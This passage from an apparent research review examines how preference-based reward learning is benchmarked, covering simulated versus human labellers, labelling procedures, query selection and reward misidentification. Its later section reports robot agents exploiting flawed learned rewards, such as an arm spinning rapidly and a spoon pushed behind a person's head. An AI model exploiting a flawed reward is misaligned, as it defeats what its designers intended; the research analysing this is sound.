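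Knox and colleagues therefore also trained each learner on the other's labels. Each did worse than with its own. The regret learner with regret labels did best overall. Of the two mismatched combinations, the partial-return learner with regret labels did better than the regret learner with partial-return labels. So on the same grids, whichever learner matches the designer's choice of labels does better.

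This matters for B-Pref because all six of its teachers compare partial returns, with or without the recency weights. Five of them add an imperfection or a different kind of answer, but none tests the central assumption of the algorithms that B-Pref compares, which is that preferences depend on partial return. An algorithm based on regret would probably be at a disadvantage with all six. Stoc, with β = 1, uses exactly the learner's formula. The algorithms still did poorly with Stoc, so a matching formula doesn't guarantee success when labels are limited, but it does favour algorithms that assume partial return over others.

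Prior knowledge that resembles the true reward can also help a learner. Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward supplied by the designer and use comparisons to learn a correction to it. For the robot arm, one of their rough rewards is the negative distance from the gripper to the object plus the negative distance from the object to its goal. The true rewards in Meta-World, the simulator they used, also depend on distances of this kind, so the rough reward already captures part of the true one. The comparison with PEBBLE, which has no such prior, shows that a good first guess reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't show how much a guess would help when nobody has managed to write down the real goal. Cao and colleagues partly address this by also testing priors with the opposite meaning, and report that their method is robust to them.

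A designer can reduce this circularity by making one set of labels with partial return and another with regret, running every learner on both, and publishing all the results. If the same algorithm wins on both sets, the choice of formula can't explain its lead. If the winner changes, the benchmark can't rank the algorithms until someone finds out which formula is closer to how people judge.

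## Collecting preferences from people

A simulated teacher follows whichever formula the designer gives it, so it can't reveal which formula people follow. Knox and colleagues tried to find out by asking people to label segments from the delivery grid. They taught the true reward to the labellers and hid it from the learning algorithm, which let them check both the labels and the learned behaviour against that reward.

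### A session on the delivery grid

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do short tasks for pay. Workers had to be in the United States, have completed at least 100 tasks and have an approval rating of at least 99%. The researchers paid each worker a flat $5, which they set to match $15 an hour.

A session began with training. The instructions described every reward as money earned or spent, so people didn't have to learn the terms "reward" and "return". The goal was to make the most money for the delivery van. Between instructions, people drove the van on practice maps, each designed to teach one or two rules. They then drove two episodes on the study's map.

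Next, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments in random order. The possible answers were "left", "right", "same" and "can't tell". The researchers treated "same" as a tie and discarded "can't tell".

The session ended with a seven-question quiz. One question asked what happens when the van runs into a house. Another asked whether hitting a roadblock is ever a good choice. The correct answer was yes, because going around it can cost more.

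### Who stayed in the dataset

Of the 143 participants, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on the quiz, and the researchers removed their data. They then removed the data of another 35 who had, at least once, preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, covering 1,245 different pairs. The human experiments cost $2,145, or about $1.18 per comparison in the final dataset.

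The sheep rule is strict and probably removed some attentive people along with the inattentive ones. A careful person who presses the wrong button 5% of the time has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of making at least one mistake across ten pairs with a sheep collision.

The screening may also have made people look more reliable than they are. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that one answer in ten is random. But when Knox and colleagues added a constant rate of random answers to their preference models, the fit didn't improve, which surprised them. A likely reason is that the screening had already removed everyone who made the most obvious mistake.

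### Which formula fits the labels

The researchers gave each preference model the true reward and measured how well it predicted the labels. They fitted only the scale of the reward, using 10-fold cross-validation. The average cross-entropy loss on the held-out data was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

These differences are small. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving each actual label a probability of about 56%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. No model could have reached a loss of zero, because the loss on every tie is at least 0.69. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagree. This makes it easier to tell the formulas apart, but the losses don't measure how well either would predict labels for ordinary pairs.

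Another test gives stronger evidence that partial return alone doesn't explain people's preferences. The researchers took pairs with the same difference in partial return and checked whether the labels correlated with the change in the van's prospects, meaning the best return still available at the end of the segment minus the best return available at the start. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). People who compared only partial returns would show no such correlation.

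Regret isn't an exact description either. The researchers fitted a more flexible model with a separate weight for each of the three quantities in the regret formula, and its loss was 0.55.

| Model | Best return from the start | Partial return | Best return from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave nearly full weight to where the van ended up but only about half weight to where it started. As a result, a van that drives as well as it can from a bad starting position gets less credit from people than it would under the regret formula.

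### Learning from the human labels

To see how many human labels each learner needed, Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 comparisons into equal parts and learned a reward from each part. With about 180 comparisons or more, both learners were near-optimal every time, and the regret learner's return was almost always slightly higher. With 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret learner was near-optimal more often. The difference in returns was statistically significant except with the smallest parts (p = 0.076). All the parts came from the same 50 people and the same map, so the results show how performance depends on the number of labels but not how it would vary with other people.

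The partial-return learner succeeded only because the researchers had gathered a second batch of pairs to help it. On the first batch of 1,437 comparisons alone, the regret learner had a normalised return of 0.999 and the partial-return learner had −12.7, far worse than random driving.

The researchers used simulated labels to investigate this failure. In the first batch, both segments in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the episode ended, if it ended. The labels therefore gave no information about whether an extra move was good or bad, because adding a constant to every move's reward doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher total.

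The second batch added pairs in which only one segment ended the episode, and pairs in which both segments reached the same ending at different times. To create the different timings, the researchers took a segment that ended on its third move, cut the first one or two moves, and filled the remaining steps with waiting after the end, at zero reward. When they later removed only the pairs in which a segment ended early, the partial-return learner's score fell back to −12.7.

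The researchers collected the second batch of data specifically to help the weaker method, which was fair to that method, and they reported the results with and without those data. But a benchmark based on only the first batch would have shown the most common learning method failing completely, while one based on both batches shows a modest difference between two successful methods. The people and the task were similar for both batches, and the different results came from the choice of pairs.

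### An assigned goal

The researchers told the labellers in this study what everything in the delivery task was worth. Labellers were supposed to use those values even if they personally thought, for example, that roadblocks matter more than coins. The study therefore tests whether people can use comparisons to convey an assigned goal to an algorithm that doesn't know it. Knox and colleagues describe this as a common design for studying methods that learn from human input, since researchers can also use the assigned goal to score the result.

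An assigned goal makes people's preferences easier to combine than they would be in real use. Combining the labels of 50 people into one dataset is reasonable if all 50 are trying to convey the same reward. If they were expressing their own values, the combined labels might not reflect anyone's values. The researchers themselves call the assumption that different people's preferences can simply be combined "convenient-but-flawed".

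Screening is easier too. The sheep rule works because the researchers know that hitting a sheep is wrong. When people label according to their own values, someone who often disagrees with the majority may be careless or may want something different, and the labels alone may not show which. A designer who removes such people as inattentive could remove a real minority preference.

A drawback of assigning the goal is that the labellers had little personal reason to care about it, since they were paid the same however well the van did. Their mistakes may differ from those of people whose own interests are at stake.

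### Changing the display, the training and the question

Labels also depend on the procedure for collecting them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could push people towards one formula or the other without changing the reward they had learned. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They tried three interventions on the delivery task, each with a control group:

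1. **Display.** The screen showed either the partial return of each segment or its regret, under the names "score" and "opportunity cost". Nobody told the labellers to use these numbers.
2. **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised on sample pairs with feedback, and then labelled new pairs according to it. In a follow-up, they learned the rule on the delivery grid but applied it in a space-themed grid with different rewards.
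3. **Question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret.

The table shows the percentage of labels that matched a noiseless simulated teacher's choices, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

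| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 50 to 65 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same grid | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new grid | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

The display had a large effect, even though people were free to ignore it. Training also worked on the original grid. On the new grid, training made people follow partial return much more closely but did not change how closely they followed regret.

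Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar world was too tiring. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had learned the regret rule rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, against 1.2 among those who had learned partial return. They also rated their ability to work out the required quantity lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. But 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so tiredness is probably not the full explanation. The control group also already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

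People agreed with the regret rule more than with the partial-return rule, but they found it harder to use and followed it less closely. In the new grid, their average agreement was 6.6 out of 7 for regret and 4.8 for partial return.

Rewording the question had a weaker effect. It raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points and had no measurable effect on agreement with regret. In a grid with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither of two new questions produced a significant shift towards its intended formula. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage a formula based on how much a segment improved the expected outcome, but it significantly improved the fit of the regret model. Designers therefore need to test a question on people before relying on it.

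Closer agreement with a formula didn't always lead to a better learned reward. Labels from people trained to use regret produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's labels when the learner also assumed regret. But labels from people trained to use partial return led to comparatively poor behaviour when the learner assumed partial return. The researchers attribute this to limits on what a learner can infer from partial-return labels.

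### Did the original training favour regret?

The control group's data in the display experiment probably overlap heavily with the earlier human dataset from Knox and colleagues. Both include 50 people, and the control group's 375 second-batch comparisons match the number implied by Knox and colleagues' totals.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they taught people the task in the same way as in the earlier study, and that everyone in the display experiment, including the control group, saw four figures while driving on the practice maps. One was the opportunity cost, another name for regret. If the original labellers practised with the same figures, their training may have encouraged them to judge by regret. The better fit of the regret model would then be weaker evidence about how people naturally judge.

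In the later training experiment, the control group saw only the "score so far", or partial return, during practice. Their labels still matched regret 69% of the time and partial return only 54% of the time. People therefore don't seem to need to see regret on the screen to label by it, though the figures shown during practice could have strengthened this tendency in the first study.

### Few people, many labels

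If ten people label 50 pairs each, the 500 labels aren't independent. If one person misunderstands the task or compares paths in an unusual way, that affects all 50 of their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their statistical tests to individual labels, so their p-values don't fully account for this dependence.

A standard correction shows how much it could matter. If there are N labels in total, m from each person, and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between people, the labels are worth about

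N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 labels, 50 per person and ρ = 0.1, that is 500/5.9, or about 85. The true value of ρ in these experiments could be higher or lower. At 0.1, the 22-point rise in agreement with partial return after training on the same grid would still stand out clearly. The ten-point rise after rewording the question, with nine people in each group, could easily be due to chance.

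Screening can also make small groups hard to compare. In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. They recruited replacements until each group had ten people. The regret training may have helped people understand the task, or the difference may be chance. Either way, the control group was more heavily selected than the regret group, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

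In the question experiment, 33 of 60 people failed the checks. Each group had nine people instead of ten because the researchers couldn't find a tenth suitable person for one group soon enough to be sure the pool of available workers hadn't changed.

### What labellers believe about the agent

The regret formula assumes that the agent will act optimally after the segment ends, but the person judging the segment may expect it to do worse. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one.

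In a simpler version, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a risky option that leads to a fork, with one branch worth 10 and the other −10. If the agent takes the good branch with probability p, the risky option is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. A labeller who expects the agent always to take the good branch (p = 1) values the risky option at 10 and prefers it, while one who thinks p is 0.3 values it at −4 and prefers the safe option. Both labellers assign the same rewards to the outcomes, but a learning algorithm that uses its own estimate of p to interpret their preferences will infer different rewards for each.

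Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's labels depend on such beliefs. They made videos in a driving simulator and randomly assigned people to three groups. One group first watched a car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash. The third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally.

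Of the 259 people who took part, 146 passed two attention checks. The researchers equalized the groups at 46 people each and used only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence. They averaged each person's answers before running the statistical tests, which avoids counting repeated answers from one person as independent evidence.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who watched no introductory video.

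This is good evidence that an introductory video can change labels, but it's less clear why. Written comments showed that people who saw the crash thought less of the car's abilities. Watching a crash might also have reminded people how much they care about safety, so the video may have changed both what they believed about the car and how they weighed the goal. Using only the most confident answers adds another uncertainty, because the videos could have affected people's confidence.

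The researchers also ran a test with simulated labels, which let them set the teacher's beliefs exactly. An agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells, and took random actions some of the time. The simulated teacher assumed a rate of random actions, which could be wrong. When the agent acted randomly half the time, a teacher with the correct belief led to an average return of −7.4, while one that expected no random actions led to −8.5. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. At a rate of 10%, however, a teacher that expected no random actions did better than one with the correct belief (3.1 against 1.5). Results in this grid therefore depend partly on how well the teacher's belief matches the agent's ability, but also on other factors.

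When a benchmark takes its segments from an agent in training, labellers may see clumsy behaviour at first and skilled behaviour later. Their expectations and labels could change as a result, even though the reward they have in mind stays the same.

### What labellers believe about the world

People can also be wrong about how the environment works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied this in a randomised trial with 211 people. They gave participants an understanding of how movement worked in a grid world, then changed that understanding with written instructions. Participants' beliefs about the grid world influenced three kinds of feedback: comparisons of two paths, corrections to a path, and decisions to switch the agent off. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through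 an intermediate step, indicated that the instructions changed the feedback by changing these beliefs. The result held when the researchers changed the grid's appearance.

The delivery grid shows how this can mislead a learner. Suppose the shortest route passes through a roadblock, which adds a penalty of 1, and the detour takes two extra moves over plain road, which add a penalty of 2. Driving through the roadblock is better, but a labeller who believes that the van would get stuck there will prefer the detour. The learner correctly models the van as getting through, so the simplest explanation for the label is that the roadblock's penalty is more than 2. The learned reward then contains a penalty that the labeller never wanted, and the agent will avoid roadblocks even when driving through them is the best choice.

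The quiz used by Knox and colleagues guards against this mistake by asking what happens at a roadblock, with "You get stuck" as one of the wrong answers. This makes the delivery labels cleaner, but they reflect fewer false beliefs than labels from untrained users might. A benchmark could keep the labels from people who failed such questions as a separate test set, to measure how much their misunderstandings damage the learned reward.

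### How people differ from simulated teachers

Without any intervention, the control groups in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments gave the same labels as a noiseless partial-return teacher 49% to 60% of the time, and the same labels as a noiseless regret teacher 56% to 73% of the time. B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which flips one label in ten, would match a noiseless partial-return teacher 90% of the time. An algorithm that performs well with Mistake has therefore been tested on labels much closer to its assumptions than the ones people gave on this grid.

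The lowest figures come from the display experiment, which included many pairs chosen because the two formulas disagree on them. The later experiments mostly used random moves from a shared starting cell, and agreement with partial return was still only 54% to 60%. Two paths of three random moves are often equally aimless, so agreement might be higher for segments in which one van clearly does better.

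Low agreement doesn't necessarily ruin the learned reward. With enough of Knox and colleagues' human labels, both learners reached near-optimal behaviour. In the Atari game Enduro, human labels led to higher scores than simulated ones. The effect of disagreement depends on which pairs people label differently and whether those differences change the best behaviour.

Simulated labels can still accurately predict some failures, such as the partial-return learner failing when its data included no segments that ended early. A designer can use a simulated teacher to find such problems cheaply before paying people.

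A designer who wants to compare the two kinds of label by the agents they produce should collect both for the same pairs and train the same algorithm on each with the same budget. The comparison also needs a trivial-reward control, because both kinds of label will look equally good on a dataset where the reward hardly matters.

### Human labels that copy the true reward

Some procedures make human labels more consistent by bringing them closer to those of a simulated teacher. The clearest case is the display intervention, which shows labellers the true return of each segment so that they can pick the higher number. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it only to show that people could be influenced, and they note that it isn't possible in practice because nobody has the true reward. A benchmark that used this display would mostly test whether people can read numbers, even if it presented the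 labels as human preferences.

Detailed written criteria cause a similar problem. In the training experiment, people labelled the final pairs by answering "which path has the highest score so far?", which is an arithmetic question with a correct answer. Experts who apply a designer's checklist to robot videos are doing much the same thing. Their labels may be accurate and useful for training a robot, but they measure how well people apply the checklist. They provide little evidence about whether the algorithm could learn from someone who recognises good behaviour but can't write down the rules.

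Every study with an assigned goal has this problem to some degree, because the labellers have to learn the true reward somehow. The delivery study reduces it by teaching people the prices beforehand and letting them weigh those prices themselves.

### What to publish about the labellers

Benchmark designers who use human labels should publish the full instructions, practice tasks, exact question and a picture of the labelling screen, since changing any of these can change the labels. They should also state how they chose the pairs and whether they added any after seeing the results. Knox and colleagues released their labels together with the training and labelling interfaces, so other researchers can repeat the procedure with new people.

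Each label should include the labeller's anonymous ID. Researchers need it to check whether a result depends on one or two unusual people, and to calculate uncertainty by resampling people instead of labels. The benchmark should also report where the labellers came from, what they were paid and basic demographic information. Knox and colleagues didn't collect demographic information, so they couldn't say which population their 50 labellers represented.

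The designer should set the rules for excluding people before collecting the main data. Both research teams chose the pass mark for their quizzes after looking at the distribution of scores, so they could have chosen a mark that happened to favour one result. The designer should also report how many people in each group failed each check, and keep their labels so that others can repeat the analysis with looser rules. Nobody can do this for the display experiment, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lost the excluded data through a data management error.

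Discarded answers need the same treatment. In the training experiment on the original grid, each group gave 500 answers. "Can't tell" accounted for 27 of them in the control group but only 3 in the group trained to use partial return. Dropping these answers removes some of the pairs people found hardest, and it removes more from the control group than from the partial return group.

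## Varying queries, data and input features

After choosing a task and a teacher, a designer must also decide how many comparisons the learner receives, how long the segments are, which pairs the teacher sees and when, and what information goes into the reward network. Any of these choices can change a method's score. To see which matter, experimenters hold the task fixed, change one choice and train the learner again.

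### The number of comparisons

Comparisons take a person's time, so Lee and colleagues score each algorithm under a fixed budget of queries (requests for one comparison each), then repeat the test with other budgets.

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) varied the number of comparisons on an 8×8 grid where the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. A simulated teacher preferred whichever segment stayed closer to the goal on average. The paper's method, PRIOR, supplements the usual loss with guesses about which states matter most. It recovered the reward from 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96.

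"Recovered" here meant that the learned reward was negative in every cell and lower in cells further from the goal. With 40 comparisons, PEBBLE got the order roughly right but made every reward positive. The labels couldn't correct this, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, both methods produced the optimal policy. Much of the difference between 40 and 96 comparisons therefore seems to come from the constant each method happens to learn. PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.54 against 0.82 for PEBBLE, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

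### Segment length

On the same grid, neither method found the goal with segments of three or five steps. With segments of eight or twelve steps, PRIOR succeeded and PEBBLE still failed to make every reward negative. But with 40 comparisons, the teacher saw four times as much behaviour in twelve-step segments as in three-step ones, which gave the longer segments an advantage apart from their length.

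*SP3O* (2026) analyses the choice of segment length with total viewing time fixed instead. If the teacher watches 2,000 steps in all, the learner can get labels for 100 pairs of ten-step segments or 20 pairs of fifty-step segments. The paper assumes that the teacher judges a segment by its rewards plus a guess about what the agent will earn afterwards. In very short segments the guess dominates, and collecting more labels doesn't remove its error. In long segments the guess matters less, but the learner gets fewer comparisons, so the estimates are noisier. The best length lies in between and depends on how well the teacher can guess.

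Long segments can also make noisy labels less informative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the learner receives one signal for each segment, and the experiments divide an episode into between 1 and 24 segments. Shorter segments helped when the signal was a yes or no, but the number of segments made little difference when the signal was the exact sum of the rewards. The probability of a yes follows an S-shaped curve as the segment's total reward increases. One extra unit of reward raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.73 if the total is 0, but by only 0.00003 if the total is 10, so the learner can hardly detect the difference. Shorter segments also provide more signals per episode, but this was equally true for the sums, so it can't fully explain why shorter segments helped with yes-or-no signals.

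Some methods set the length of the labelled segments separately from the length of the segments used to train the policy. *PAWS* (2026) varies only the second. It trains one scoring network on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then updates the policy with segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. Across ten robot tasks and five seeds, the success rate fell each time the segments got shorter. The labels were identical, so the whole drop came from policy training.

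Some designers use comparisons of whole trajectories instead of segments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does so because people's judgements of short segments fit regret better than partial return. Comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to infer which steps led to the preference.

### Which pairs to ask about

Many methods select the pairs of segments expected to be most informative, usually those on which several reward networks disagree. Shin and colleagues measure disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that score segment A above segment B. With seven networks, a 4–3 split gives 0.24, a 6–1 split gives 0.12 and full agreement gives 0.

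They also tested information gain, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction),

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certain outcome. If every network gives A a 50% chance, both terms are 1 and the gain is 0. The networks agree that the pair is a toss-up, so a label would teach them little. If half the networks give A a 99% chance and the other half give it 1%, the average is again 50%, but each network is nearly certain. The gain is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, because the label will show that half of them are wrong.

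Lee and colleagues compared several selection rules for PEBBLE on the four-legged robot, with ten runs of each. Choosing pairs by disagreement, or by the entropy of a single network's prediction, worked better than choosing at random. Choosing pairs that differed as much as possible from one another did no better than random and took longer to compute. When the teacher could declare ties, the uncertainty-based rules received more of them than the other rules, because close calls are often true ties, but still led to higher returns.

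Shin and colleagues tested active selection on recorded data. On the small maze, the learner started with five random comparisons and added one in each of five rounds. Selecting comparisons by disagreement gave an average score of 93.5, and selecting them at random gave 78.2. On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the score with the true reward.

These averages cover only three seeds. The paper's appendix also gives interquartile means, which put less weight on the best and worst runs. On that measure, active selection scores 96.2 and random selection 89.5, a smaller gap than the 15 points between the averages. For three runs, the middle score equals twice the interquartile mean minus the ordinary mean. If both tables describe the same runs, the middle run scored about 99 with active selection and 101 with random selection. One failed run, with a score of 33 or less, would then account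 for the apparent disadvantage of random selection. This reconstruction is uncertain because the kitchen figures in the two tables can't come from the same three runs. Still, it shows that the 15-point difference is weak evidence for active selection.

Random selection also outscored disagreement on the traffic-merging task, by 110.1 to 89.0, although the paper's discussion says disagreement did better on all five tasks. The ranking depends on the optimiser too. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with CQL, the best way to estimate uncertainty changed from an ensemble of networks to dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network.

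The advantage of active selection can depend on the number of initial comparisons. On one halfcheetah dataset, Shin and colleagues found that the advantage was largest with 50 initial comparisons and smaller with 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 were too few for the networks to estimate their own uncertainty, while 100 random ones were already enough to learn a good reward.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to train a model of how the environment behaves, found that active selection helped when correcting an existing model but helped little when training from scratch, possibly because an untrained model is about equally uncertain everywhere, so no query is much more informative than the others. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting goals, gained only modestly from entropy-based selection,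 and its main experiments used randomly chosen pairs.

### When to ask

Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of queries during training, keeping the total fixed but asking at a constant, falling or rising rate. The falling schedule began with twice as many queries per session as the constant one, and the rising schedule with half as many. Neither brought a large gain on most tasks. In contrast, Christiano and colleagues saw failures on Pong when they asked all the queries at the start.

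Timing matters more if the agent asks while it is doing the task. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, studied a robot that already knows how to do many tasks but not which one the person wants. At any moment, it can ask the person to choose between two actions. Their method asks when the answer is worth enough:

value of a question = expected return of the best action after the answer − expected return of the best action without it.

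Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a fork, and a correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. An agent earns at best 0.5 on average without asking which way to turn and 1 with a reliable answer, so the question is worth 0.5. Ten steps before the fork, going straight ahead is best wherever the goal is, so asking which way to step there is worth nothing.

(The formula printed in the paper finds the best action separately for every possible task and then averages. On average, an answer can't change that quantity, so the formula always gives zero. A designer who reuses it should average over tasks first and then pick the best action.)

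Myers and colleagues compared this method with asking at random times and with asking whenever the agent was uncertain about the value of its best action. In three grid worlds, the uncertainty rule did significantly worse than random timing. The agent could reach the goal from anywhere, so its estimated returns were similar for all goals, and its uncertainty depended little on whether it was at a fork. The rule is also deterministic, so an agent that fails to ask in some state may never ask there. In a driving study with 22 people, the agent using the uncertainty rule asked 10.3 questions on average, 8.5 of them repeats of the previous step's question. With the method based on the value of a question, it asked 8.2 and repeated none.

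### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

Researchers select better queries on the assumption that more informative labels will correct the reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested reward learning with plentiful, correct labels. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts unseen comparisons well but produces poor behaviour.

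The experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it taking random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They paired all 324 recorded trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and labelled each one using the true reward. They fitted a reward network to these labels and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps.

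The table gives averages over three seeds. In the last three columns, the first figure is for the agent trained on the learned reward and the second is for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
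| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

On Reacher, the learned reward ranked nearly 97% of the test pairs correctly, but the agent trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time.

The third column rules out optimiser failure as the explanation. If the optimiser had failed, the agent trained on the true reward would probably have scored higher under both rewards. Instead, on all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the agent trained on it, even though that agent did worse under the true reward. The optimiser had found behaviour that the learned reward wrongly favoured. Any benchmark could include this check, because it needs no further training, only a few episodes from each agent scored under both rewards.

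The halfcheetah robot gave the opposite result. With 52,326 comparisons, the agent trained on the learned reward earned a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the agent trained on the true reward. The agent trained on the true reward also scored higher on the learned reward, 816 to 191, so the learned reward was roughly right and the optimiser failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues think the reward was easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

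### Why more of the same data didn't help

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Joint speed isn't part of the true reward, but in the recordings, higher speeds happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards. The learned reward therefore gave a small bonus for speed. The arm never spun fast enough in the recordings for the bonus to matter, so it barely reduced test accuracy. But an agent that spun much faster could earn far more from the bonus than from reaching the target.

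In Feeding, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. If a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth has a position of +10, a reward equal to minus the position is −10 there and 0 at the mouth, the same as a reward for closeness. Behind the head, at a position of −10, the reward for closeness falls to −10, but the position-based reward rises to +10. The agent learned the position-based reward, so it pushed the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

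The researchers repeated the experiment with 780 and 7,140 comparisons. Success on Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but on Reacher it rose only from 4% to 5% and then 10%, and on Itch Scratching it stayed near zero. All the trajectories came from the same kind of noisy expert. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories, since each trajectory appears in many pairs. A benchmark should therefore report the number of distinct segments as well as comparisons.

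Tien and colleagues tested whether asking about new behaviour would help, since the teacher could then mark the spinning as bad. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and briefly retrained both the reward and the agent. Test error stayed low, but the agent still behaved poorly. They call the experiment preliminary, and it tested only one schedule, so it's weak evidence against learning from new queries in general.

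### Distractor features

A distractor feature is an input to the reward network that has no effect on the true reward but may correlate with it in the data. In the Reacher task, the reward network receives 13 numbers. Five affect the true reward: the distance to the target in three directions and the force at two joints. The other eight, which describe the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's position, are distractors. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed all eight, and worsened as they left more in. The random inputs in DERAIL's NoisyObs task are easier for a network to ignore because they don't correlate with the reward.

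Removing distractors didn't help on Feeding. The robot's main error there came from using a relevant feature as a signed position instead of a distance. A benchmark that tests robustness only by adding irrelevant inputs would miss this kind of error.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately built the correlation into the task. A robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, which always has the same colour in training. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 98% to 54% on a picking task, but only from 100% to 99% on a pushing task. With camera images instead of numerical readings, it fell from 83% to 17% on picking and from 100% to 5% on pulling. Scores that far below 50% mean that the network was mostly choosing by colour. All figures are averages over three seeds.

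Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the standard methods. If the larger cube is always red, "prefer red" explains every label as well as "prefer large" does, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two. The score then depends on which feature the network happens to learn first. Adding a few pairs with a large blue cube would give every method the missing information.

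Hwang and colleagues' method adds a written reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". One version reached 91% on the colour-swapped picking task with 2,000 comparisons, and the method still reached 78% when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons. Because the reason names the correct feature, a comparison with a reason carries more information than one without. Labelling time would therefore be a better measure of the labelling budget here than the number of comparisons.

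Reward models for language have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats the length and style of a response as distractors. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a small artificial test in which the model picks the odd one out of five foods. If four of the foods are always fruits in training, the right answer is always the one that isn't a fruit. When the common category changed, a model trained this way often did no better than chance.

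### Model capacity

Tien and colleagues tried reward networks of several sizes and found that larger networks gave a steady benefit only on Feeding with the largest dataset. On Reacher with the same amount of data, performance first improved with size and then fell below that of the smallest network. On the smallest datasets, larger networks seemed to do worse.

A larger network can fit the recorded behaviour more closely, but the recordings don't determine what it should predict in situations they don't cover. Comparing two algorithms that use networks of different sizes can therefore unfairly favour either one, and the network that suits one dataset size may not suit another.

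### Label noise

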